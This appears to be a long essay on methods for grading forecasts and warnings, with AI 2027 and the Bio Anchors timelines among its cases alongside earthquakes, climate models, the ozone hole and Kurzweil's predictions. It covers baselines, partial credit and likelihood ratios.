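In November, the evidence instead suggested that this part of the scenario was ahead of schedule. METR, an outside evaluator, had access to internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice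 as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all think an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028. The five-month lead comes from one measure at one company, so it doesn't replace the August grade of 70 to 90 percent, which covered many measures. But it shows how quickly a scenario can go from looking slow to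 looking fast.

So any credit *AI 2027* earns before its central events is provisional. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't show that automating it leads to superintelligence. Progress might stall for lack of data from other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts point in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

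The catastrophe itself is even less certain than the steps leading to it. Every milestone on the way to superintelligence could arrive on schedule and the machines could still turn out to be safe. The scenario would then deserve high marks as a forecast of technology but low marks as a warning. If development slows and the same disaster happens in 2032, it would deserve higher marks as a warning than as a forecast. A pace multiplier measures how fast events are moving along a predicted path, so it is useful only while events follow that path.

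### The person who warns every year

The main objection to tolerance windows is that they reward people who issue the same warning every year. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, independently of other years. A forecaster who picks a year at random has a 5 percent chance of being right. If the grader also accepts the five years on either side, the window is 11 years long and the chance of a hit rises to 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 percent, even though the forecaster knows nothing more.

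Repeating the warning every year makes this worse. The chance of at least one such disaster over a 30-year career is 79 percent, and whenever it comes, the forecaster will have a recent warning to point to. A disaster in the middle of a long career would fall inside the windows of 11 yearly warnings, and a grader who counted all 11 as successes would be rewarding persistence.

The grader should subtract a no-skill baseline, the score that someone with no insight would earn under the same rules. With an 11-year window the baseline is 43 percent, so a forecaster who scores 43 percent gets no credit. One who scores 60 percent has gained 17 of a possible 57 points, for a skill score of 0.30. The grader should also count each disaster only once, so that one piece of luck doesn't look like a long record of success.

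The tornado figures show why the baseline has to match the region. On the Great Plains, about 74 percent of false alarms fell on a day when the same office confirmed a tornado, compared with 57 percent in the West. Barnes and colleagues attribute the gap to the West's fewer tornadic storms, shorter-lived tornadoes and poorer radar coverage, so it doesn't mean that Plains forecasters were better at near misses. A wide window gives more credit wherever the event is common and easy to detect.

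Past earthquakes at Parkfield struck once every 22 years on average. If they came at random at that rate, the chance of one in the eight years from 1985 to 1992 would be about 31 percent. A forecast of 31 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.10 (lower is better), while the Survey's forecast of 95 percent scored 0.90. Extending the window to the end of 2004 makes the Survey's forecast correct, but random earthquakes would produce at least one in a window that long about 60 percent of the time. The forecast still gets credit for naming the size and the stretch of fault, although the earlier earthquakes had made both fairly easy to guess.

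For *AI 2027*, the nearest thing to a baseline is what other people predicted, or what they would have predicted by extending existing trends. The AI Futures Project concedes that one of the scenario's correct descriptions, of how companies train their models to follow written rules, was already true when the scenario came out. It also compares some results with a 2025 survey of forecasters. Like the scenario, the respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench, predicting a score of 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual score was 81 percent. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while the scenario's figure for OpenAI was only 10 percent too low. The revenue forecast therefore deserves more credit than the multiplier alone would give it.

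A grader can compare forecasts more finely when forecasters attach a probability to each possible year, by rewarding them for putting most of it near the right date, though some scores of this kind are open to manipulation. Grading is harder for harms that have never happened. There is no annual rate for human extinction by AI, so nobody can calculate how often an uninformed person would predict it correctly to within five years, and the grader has to choose a rate. At 0.1 percent a year, a guess of an 11-year window would be right by luck about 1 percent of the time, so a correct prediction would be remarkable. At 5 percent a year, the same guess would be right about 43 percent of the time.

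## Credit for the parts that came true

Grading by closeness doesn't count whether a warning got the cause right, so someone who guessed at random that Fenmoor would flood in 2023 would score higher than the engineer who inspected the dam. Grading by parts scores each claim in a warning separately. The engineer gets 1 for mechanism and 0 for timing, scale and form, an average of 0.25.

Graders who work this way usually give the mechanism the most weight. A correct date may be luck, but someone who understands how seepage destroys an earth dam can apply that knowledge to the next dam. If the mechanism counts for half the total, the engineer's grade rises to 0.50.

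### Half marks

The simplest rubric has three grades: hit, partial and miss. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of its 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The score is 48 percent if only hits count and 57 percent if partials get half credit.

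How much credit a partial gets matters most in a year with many partials. The predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 53 percent on hits alone and 59 percent with half credit for partials. The ten from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, so the forecasters' score collapsed to 20 percent on hits alone but was 45 percent with half credit, which is a moderately bad year.

Under these rules, a partial is a prediction that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company behind the trend. It can earn half credit, but a prediction that comes true late earns nothing. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.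 Its editors accept the grade because they think it must be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing.

Some predictions get partial credit because part of the outcome isn't known yet. One of the 2025 predictions was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. According to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, the opposition did become a major campaign issue, but the grading came out before anyone knew its effect on the November results, so the prediction got half credit.

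Other graders have a separate mark for lateness. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to judge 100 technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The five grades ran from "Bingo" to "What?", with "Not Yet" in the middle, and each forecast's final rating was the average of the experts' grades. The middle grade distinguishes late forecasts from wrong ones, but averaging can blur that distinction. If four experts give a forecast the second-best grade and four give it the second-worst, the average is "Not Yet", even though none of them chose that grade.

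### Two report cards for Ray Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in detail in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By his reckoning, 86 percent were correct or essentially correct.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Of their assessments, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false", with the rest undecided. A second group of volunteers, on another website, was harsher, at 30 percent true and 57 percent false.

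Lateness explains little of the gap. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for 12 predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. One was that the best supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second, a speed IBM then planned to reach in 2012. He argued that he had dated his predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. But without those 12 predictions, his score is still 78 percent. Armstrong's volunteers were also fairly lenient about dates, since the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil: The Gory Details* gave every prediction two extra years.

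Most of the disagreement must be about what the predictions meant and whether events matched them. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing music players clipped to blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Armstrong had told the volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt.

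The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment of the same book, in which Kurzweil listed 108 predictions and counted 102, or 94 percent, as entirely or essentially correct. His score was eight points lower when he divided the book into 147 predictions. Armstrong told the nine volunteers to judge each statement apart from its neighbours, but the second group didn't get that instruction. This may partly explain their lower marks, because a reader who has just rejected one sentence may be less generous to the next.

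### Rerunning a forecast with the real inputs

The calculation behind a warning can be sound even when its inputs are wrong. Conditional grading means repeating the calculation with the inputs that actually occurred. If the Fenmoor engineer had used a formula for how fast seepage erodes an embankment at a given water level, the grader would enter the real water levels and check whether the formula gave a date near 2023.

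Climate projections are well suited to partial credit because a forecast of warming depends both on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and on how much gas people emit. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that a model with perfect physics would still have forecast the wrong amount of warming if it had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did.

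Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, graded 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the predicted warming with temperature records up to 2017, or up to the projection's last year if that was earlier. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7, so the quantity they compared was

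implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × warming ÷ human-caused change in forcing.

A model that predicted 0.5 °C of warming from a forcing of 1 watt would have an implied figure of 1.85 °C. If the real forcing turned out to be 2 watts, the model's temperature forecast would probably be too low, but the 1.85 °C figure could still be right.

A projection passed if uncertainty could explain its difference from the observations. Ten of the 17 passed the plain comparison and 14 passed the corrected one. The best-known projection helped by the correction is the middle scenario that Hansen, the climate scientist who bet on record temperatures, published in 1988. It overestimated the later warming by about 54 percent, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did. For a given amount of forcing, the model was therefore too warm by only about 21 percent (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21),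 which is within the uncertainty.

The correction can also take credit away. A projection by Mitchell in 1970 had a skill score of 0.91 on the plain comparison, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. After the correction, its score fell to 0.41 and it no longer passed. It had scored well at first because two errors roughly cancelled out. Like other models of its time, it left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the response too strong, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which kept the forcing low.

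Across all 17 projections, the average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction by Hausfather and colleagues, so the correction redistributed credit more than it increased it. The gains do look real for the five projections that went from failing to passing. Their skill scores also rose, so they didn't pass merely because forcing is harder to measure than temperature.

Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to predict emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth. That is a fair defence of the physics. But someone in 1988 who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be also needed a good guess about emissions, so the relevant test for that person is how closely the predicted temperature matched the observed one, with no adjustment for emissions.

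### Bio Anchors

Alexander (2026) describes a similar case in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then estimated when AI companies would have that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

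The key quantity was effective compute, the amount of computing available multiplied by how efficiently programmers use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

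Most of the error came from one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by about 30 percent a year, but the real figure was about 200 percent. Her main source was a study showing that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. That is a gain of about 68 percent a year, which she reduced because she thought progress towards AGI would be slower. She also told readers she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

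In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model with a median date of 2043. John Crox later reran it with measured growth rates and got 2030. Alexander thinks this vindicates the general approach, though he accepts that Cotra's conclusion was wrong and notes that her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

The vindication is weaker than the one for climate models. Hausfather and colleagues could compare their corrected projections with measured temperatures, but AGI has not arrived, so the rerun's date of 2030 can only be compared with what other forecasters now believe. The rerun also keeps Cotra's estimate of how much computation AGI requires, which nobody can check yet. The speed of AI progress was a large part of the question she was trying to answer, so replacing her assumption about it is more like correcting a climate model's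 physics than correcting its emissions.

Hindsight is a further problem, because a grader who knows the answer can look for whichever input would fix the forecast. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have found the resulting date implausible and adjusted something else. The fairest grade is probably high marks for identifying effective compute as the thing to measure and low marks for the date.

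### The hole in the ozone layer

Conditional grading can't help a model that lacks a step. In 1973, manufacturers were using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. That year, James Lovelock and colleagues reported that, for two common types of CFC, nearly all that had ever been produced was still in the atmosphere. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, they saw "no conceivable hazard" in this.

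The next year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join, and the chlorine is free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules.

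The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. In a 1982 summary, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that if production of the two main CFCs continued at 1977 levels, global ozone would eventually fall by 5 to 7 percent. Public interest in ozone depletion faded.

In 1985 Farman and colleagues reported that a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Their report shocked the scientific community, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*. The hole comes back every spring. *Persistent extreme ultraviolet irradiance in Antarctica despite the ozone recovery onset* describes how the ozone overhead drops below 220 Dobson units inside the hole, often over an area larger than the continent. That is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 2.2 millimetres thick at sea level. Virtually all the ozone between 14 and 22 kilometres up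 disappeared, according to *UV-Protective Compounds in Marine Organisms from the Southern Ocean*.

Molina and Rowland had described reactions between gases, which destroy most ozone much higher up, where loose oxygen atoms are plentiful. The Antarctic winter is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the surface of the cloud particles release chlorine from the stable compounds that normally hold it. When the sun returns in spring, chlorine monoxide molecules join in pairs, sunlight splits the pairs, and the freed chlorine destroys ozone without needing loose oxygen atoms. *Theoretical investigations on mechanisms and kinetics of the CH3CFClO2· with ClO· reaction* attributes about 70 percent of the Antarctic loss to this cycle.

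| Part | The warning as it stood in 1982 | What happened over Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone through reactions between gases | Chlorine from CFCs destroyed ozone, with help from reactions on cloud particles |
| Timing | A gradual loss with no date | A severe loss by 1985 |
| Scale | 5 to 7 percent of global ozone | Nearly all the ozone at some heights |
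| Form | A slow thinning worldwide | A deep hole over one region each spring |

With equal weights, a grader who gives full marks for mechanism and none for the rest would score the work 0.25, the same as the Fenmoor engineer. A stricter grader might give only half a mark for mechanism, because the cloud reactions were missing, for a score of 0.125. Both scores are oddly low for work that later earned a share of a Nobel Prize.

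The rubric goes wrong partly because it ignores the direction of the errors. Ozone loss over Antarctica was faster and deeper than anyone had forecast, so nobody could accuse Molina and Rowland of exaggerating. Their forecast of 5 to 7 percent was also a long-run global average, which a seasonal hole over one continent doesn't contradict, so a careful grader might not grade the forecast on scale. Observations in the late 1980s showed the thinning they had predicted in the upper stratosphere.

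The repair to the theory was good by Popper's standard. Chemists kept chlorine in the theory and added a step that implied unusual amounts of chlorine monoxide over Antarctica in spring, which other scientists could measure.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose two people had published warnings about the 2023 flood at Fenmoor. Warner X correctly said that seepage would cause it and that about 60 people would die, but named the wrong year and embankment. Warner Y named the right year, embankment and death toll, but said an earthquake would cause it.

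| | Warner X | Warner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Right | Wrong |
| Timing | Wrong | Right |
| Scale | Right | Right |
| Form | Wrong | Right |
| Grade with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Grade with half the weight on mechanism | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In the last row, each of the other three parts has a sixth of the weight, so X gets 1/2 + 1/6 and Y gets 3/6. If the mechanism has weight *w* and the other parts share the rest equally, X's grade is *w* + (1 − *w*)/3 and Y's is 1 − *w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.4, so anyone who gives the mechanism more than 40 percent of the weight will grade X higher than Y.

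The flood itself doesn't determine which side of that line is correct. An insurer that wanted to know when and where to expect claims could reasonably give the mechanism little weight, while a regulator choosing someone to inspect other dams would give it a lot. But a grader who already likes X or Y might choose weights to get the result they want. They could also skew the list of parts this way, since it depends on the vocabulary they start with.

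The grader should set the weights in advance, as with a tolerance window. It is too late to do this for old warnings, but a grader can still publish the separate marks and the weight at which the ranking flips. A reader learns more from "X wins if mechanism counts for more than 40 percent" than from scores of 0.67 and 0.50.

A more drastic solution is to give a warning no credit for its other parts if it has the wrong mechanism. Y would then score zero. This has some appeal, because Y's correct details do look like luck. But it requires judging the mechanism either right or wrong, and the ozone case shows that a mechanism can identify the right cause while only partly explaining how it does the damage.

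### Parts that anyone would have got right

Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, but complained that the second was only trivially true. Grading the statements separately gives the pair 50 percent, although the only correct part was that local roads would stay mostly conventional. Under Armstrong's instructions, volunteers could not mark a statement down for being trivial, so a forecaster could improve a bad record by adding safe predictions.

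The obvious fix is to grade difficulty as well as truth. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports on a project in which the consultancy Arb Research collected predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The figures below leave out ambiguous cases.

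| Writer | Correct, all predictions | Correct, difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 of 52 (44 percent) | 10 of 21 (48 percent) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 of 277 (47 percent) | 14 of 24 (58 percent) |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32 percent) | 1 of 17 (6 percent) |

Heinlein scores somewhat lower than the other two across all predictions. He got almost none of the hard ones right, because many of his successes were easy predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. The samples are small, but the gap between 6 percent and about 50 percent is too large for bad luck alone to explain.

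A grader can also apply the no-skill baseline to each part. If an uninformed person would get a part right with probability *b*, a correct answer earns 1 − *b* and a wrong one loses *b*, so guessing earns nothing on average. Suppose *b* is 0.98 for ordinary local roads and 0.05 for intelligent highways. Kurzweil gains 0.02 for the first and loses 0.05 for the second, so the pair scores −0.03 instead of 50 percent. This scheme deducts little for bold claims that fail and gives almost no credit for padding a forecast with safe ones.

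Both replies depend on judging how obvious a claim was before it came true, and people who know the outcome are bad at this. In the comments on Armstrong's results, two readers argued over Kurzweil's prediction that China would become a powerful economic player. One thought it was quite obvious, while the other answered that China could have stagnated as Japan had, and that people had once praised Japan's planners just as confidently. Another commenter remembered reading Kurzweil's book soon after it came out and marking which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies annotated like that would be better evidence of what was obvious in 1999 than the judgment of any panel assembled afterwards.

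## Credit for predicting better than rival views

How obvious a claim was beforehand depends on what other people expected at the time. Comparing a warning with rival views makes those expectations part of the grade. The warning earns credit if it gave what happened a higher probability than a competing view did, and loses credit if it gave a lower one.

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened under one view divided by its probability under a rival view. If a warner gave a flood a 20 percent chance and a rival gave it 4 percent, the flood favours the warner by 5 to 1. A ratio below 1 favours the rival. Safe predictions, like Kurzweil's about ordinary local roads, earn no credit because the rival makes them too, so the ratio is 1. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) uses a similar comparison to score weather and climate models against a naive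 forecast. The score needs no separate weight for difficulty, because when a quantity is easier to predict, the naive forecast is also better and so harder to beat.

### Right about the kind, beaten on the form

Suppose a warner gives a kind of disaster a 20 percent chance of happening within ten years. It could take any of 20 forms, and the warner considers them equally likely, so each gets 1 percent. A rival gives the whole kind only 2 percent, but assigns all of it to one form. The disaster then happens in that form.

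| Question | Warner | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this kind of disaster happen? | 20 percent | 2 percent | 10 |
| If so, does it take this form? | 5 percent | 100 percent | 1/20 |
| Does it happen in this form? | 1 percent | 2 percent | 1/2 |

Multiplying the first two ratios gives the third. The warner wins 10 to 1 on the kind but loses 1 to 2 on the full description, and the grader doesn't have to decide how many marks the form is worth. Defining the kind more broadly would change the first two ratios but not the third.

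But the rival took a much bigger risk. If the disaster had taken any of the other 19 forms, the rival would have given it no chance, and the ratio would have been infinite against it. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that likelihood ratios have no upper limit, so a few observations can dominate a comparison. If the rival had spread a tenth of its 2 percent across the other forms, the ratio would have stayed finite whichever form the disaster took, and the rival would still have won on the form that occurred, by 1.8 to 1.

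### What quiet years cost

Timing works in a similar way. Suppose a warner gives a disaster a 10 percent chance each year and a rival gives it 1 percent. If it comes in the first year, the ratio is 10. Each quiet year counts in the rival's favour, because the rival gave it a 99 percent chance and the warner only 90 percent. If the disaster comes after *n* quiet years, the ratio is

10 × (0.90 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ.

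| Quiet years before the disaster | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 4.2 |
| 24 | 1.0 |
| 39 | 0.24 |

The warner loses credit gradually, as under grading by closeness, but the grader doesn't have to choose a tolerance window. Bolder warnings lose credit faster. A more cautious warner who said 3 percent a year would start with a ratio of only 3 to 1 but still be ahead by 1.8 to 1 after 24 quiet years.

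The quiet years at Parkfield up to 1993 had a 5 percent chance under the Survey's failed forecast and a 69 percent chance if earthquakes struck at random, so they favoured the random view by about 14 to 1. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, list the forecast's failure among the reasons seismologists now regard the theory of regular, similar-sized earthquakes as an oversimplification.

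Judging forecasts only after a disaster leaves out the quiet years and can favor forecasters who exaggerate. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and two forecasters. The first made the best use of the available information, and the second added the same large amount to each of the first's forecasts. Over all outcomes, the exaggerated forecasts had about four times the average error (2.51 against 0.64), but among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, they had the smaller error (1.16 against 1.35).

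### Weight of evidence

Alan Turing used these ratios for codebreaking in the Second World War, and his colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, developed the idea further. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good defines the weight as the logarithm of the ratio, so weights can be added instead of multiplying ratios. In Turing's unit, the deciban, a ratio of 10 has a weight of 10, a ratio of 2 about 3, and a ratio of 20 about 13. The warner who was right about the kind of disaster gains 10 decibans for that and loses about 13 for the form. The total is about −3 decibans, which corresponds to a ratio of 1 to 2.

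I. J. Good thought that a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence people could perceive. A quiet year counts only 0.4 decibans against a warner who said 10 percent, so it hardly feels like evidence, but 24 quiet years cancel the whole gain from being right. This may help explain how people who warn every year keep their reputations.

How likely the warner is to be right depends on the odds beforehand as well as the weight of evidence. If a theory started at 100 to 1 against, a gain of 10 decibans leaves it at 10 to 1 against. Leaving the earlier odds out of the grade is an advantage, because people who trusted the warner to different degrees can still agree on how far one event should move them.

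Weights of evidence also suit rare events better than the Brier score does. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000, roughly what forecasters estimated near L'Aquila, Italy, just before the 2009 earthquake. Serafini and colleagues show that a forecaster who calls such an earthquake impossible will on average get a better Brier score than one who says 3 in 1,000. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the forecaster who calls the earthquake impossible has an infinitely bad expected score. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is the weight of evidence.

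### Facts that rivals did not expect

The philosopher Imre Lakatos had already made rivals central to judging theories. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argues that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas that they refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He judges a programme by whether it predicts novel facts, meaning ones that its rivals had never imagined or had ruled out. Using Newton's theory, Edmond Halley calculated that a comet would return in 72 years, and it returned on schedule. One rival theory held that comets moved in straight lines and so would never return, and a more popular one treated them as signs of God's anger. The probability that Newton's theory gave the return is many times higher than that from a rival that gave it almost no chance.

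In a degenerating programme, by contrast, theorists explain only facts they already know. Lakatos, like Popper, thought that Marxists did this. The Fenmoor engineer would do the same by announcing in 2024 that seepage always breaks the smaller embankment first. That revised theory makes the 2023 flood almost certain, but a grader should give it credit only for predicting later floods.

Using the likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee that this rule is followed, because the formula doesn't include the date when anyone formed a view. Philosophers have long argued about whether that date should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone fitted the theory to it afterwards. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the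 Methodology of Science*, recounts that two of Lakatos's students, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, became leading Bayesians, although Lakatos was not one. Hudson, in *Howson on Novel Prediction*, describes the position on novel prediction in their 1993 book as largely negative.

The dispute matters less for public warnings, because a statement made after the disaster isn't a warning. A theory published beforehand can still be a problem if its author had already used the evidence that supposedly confirms it. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, notes that whether the author used the evidence is harder to check than a publication date.

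Lakatos also held that critics should be lenient with young research programmes, which may take decades to produce results, and that they cannot refute a theory without offering a better one. Likelihood ratios make the second idea precise by comparing the probabilities that rival views gave to what happened. If a warner and a rival gave a disaster the same low probability, its occurrence does not favour either view.

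### Probabilities that nobody wrote down

Most warnings don't state probabilities, so a grader has to reconstruct them, usually knowing how things turned out. Even the Fenmoor engineer stated only one probability, for the main embankment. Suppose the rival view is that a dam has a 2 percent chance per decade of failing through seepage. The main embankment held. The engineer's probability for that outcome was 30 percent and the rival view's was about 98 percent, a ratio of 0.31.

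Seepage then broke another embankment within three years. The rival's probability for that was about 0.6 percent, but the engineer never stated a probability. An engineer who expected the erosion to continue until something gave way might have said 20 percent, which would make the ratio for this step 33 and the overall ratio about 10 to 1 in the engineer's favour. An engineer who took the main embankment's survival as a sign that the seepage was harmless might have said 2 percent, which would make the overall ratio about 1 to 1. A grader who knows about the flood will easily believe that the engineer would have said 20 percent.

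One reply is Good's argument that in legal cases a ratio is easier to judge than the two probabilities in it, which are often absurdly small. He recommended splitting the evidence into pieces and checking that the judgments are consistent. A grader can also publish the ratio for a range of plausible readings. At Fenmoor the ratio runs from 1 to 10, so the events may raise the engineer's credit a lot and probably don't lower it. Ehrlich's famine forecast is easier to grade. If he meant a probability of 80 to 95 percent, the ratio is between 2.5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favor of a rival who gave even odds.

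Reconstruction is hardest when the disaster takes a form nobody considered. Hartmann describes this as a general problem for Bayesians, who can update only on possibilities they have already given a probability. Earthquake forecasters face a practical version. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) compared two models over 288 months. When an area had more earthquakes than any of a model's simulations produced, the researchers could extrapolate a probability, assign a small fixed one or leave the case out, and their choice could significantly change the result.

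### How much one event can show

A single disaster can also favour the wrong side. Suppose the rival's estimate of 1 percent a year is exactly right and the warner's 10 percent is far too high. In one year out of 100, on average, the disaster happens anyway and the evidence favours the warner by a factor of 10. In the other 99, the factor is 0.91. The average is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.91, or 1. Good credits Turing with the general theorem that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. A wrong view therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of beating the true one by 10 to 1 or more. This makes such a success unlikely for one mistaken warner chosen in advance, but several out of a hundred could easily have one.

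The evidence can also be weaker than expected. In an example by Good, an experiment should on average yield 16 decibans in favour of the truth, a factor of 40. If the weight of evidence follows a bell curve, there is a 1 in 6 chance of getting less than 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5.

Seismologists avoid this problem by using many events. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) compared models for Italy on 1,834 earthquakes. Nobody can do that with catastrophes, but a theory usually makes smaller predictions that can be checked. If the engineer's theory predicted each of ten independent water readings slightly better than the rival did, with a ratio of 1.25 for each, the readings together would favour the engineer by about 9 to 1. That is nearly as much support as a correct warning would provide in the first year of the timing example, and it doesn't depend on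 a disaster happening.

### Who the fair rival is

The choice of rival can decide the grade. Suppose a warner gave a disaster a 10 percent chance and it happened.

| Rival | Rival's probability | Ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official planners | 0.5 percent | 20 | 13 |
| Base rate | 1 percent | 10 | 10 |
| Informed sceptic | 5 percent | 2 | 3 |

These grades don't conflict, because each uses a different baseline. Zhuang and Sornette make this point about earthquake models, which researchers may compare with pure chance or with the best existing model. The gains can be added together. Here the sceptic beat the base rate by 7 decibans and the warner beat the sceptic by 3, so the warner beat the base rate by 10.

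Official plans are the natural comparison for judging whether a warning told the government anything new. They were written before the event, so hindsight can't have shaped them. But a plan records what officials prepared for, which may not be what they thought most likely, and a warning could easily predict better than a government that had ignored the danger.

A base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, is harder to dispute if any such events have occurred, but the grader still has to choose which events count as similar. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that pooling cases with different base rates can distort a score. Suppose it rains on 90 percent of days in one town and 10 percent in another. A forecaster who gives those figures every day knows nothing about tomorrow's weather in particular, yet will have an average Brier score of 0.09, which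 beats the 0.25 for the pooled rate of 50 percent. The Fenmoor engineer should likewise have to beat the failure rate of ageing earth dams, because the rate for all dams would be too easy to beat.

Past data can help in choosing the rival forecast. To grade Hansen's 1988 warming forecast, Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, needed a naive forecast made without a climate model. Annan's blog post *Wiley Interdisciplinary Reviews* (2010) gives two candidates, no change and a continuation of the recent trend. No change had done better over the historical record, in which earlier trends had ended abruptly, so it became the baseline. Hansen's forecast was too warm but much closer than no change. Annan thought that for a forecast made in 2010, most people would expect a continued trend to be the more accurate baseline, so a new forecast would have more difficulty beating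 it. One commenter replied that any halfway reasonable climate model would get 20 years of global temperature about right. If so, the forecast was good evidence for climate models in general but earned Hansen little credit over other modellers.

Simple rivals can predict surprisingly well. Suckling and Smith (2013) compared climate models' forecasts for the coming years with those of several statistical models and found that the climate models did not predict significantly better than one of them.

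The best rival for judging the theory behind a warning is an informed sceptic, someone who knew the same evidence and drew a different conclusion. At Fenmoor, that might be a second engineer who saw the same damp patches and blamed the rain. A grader might wrongly pick the most foolish sceptic available, or treat people who doubted different things as one opponent. The second mistake is easy to make with AI, where some sceptics doubted the technology and others doubted only the danger. Sometimes there is no serious rival. *Can we trust climate models?* (Hargreaves and Annan, 2014) found no credible climate models built on fundamentally different principles, and took this as a sign that such models had not worked well enough to survive.

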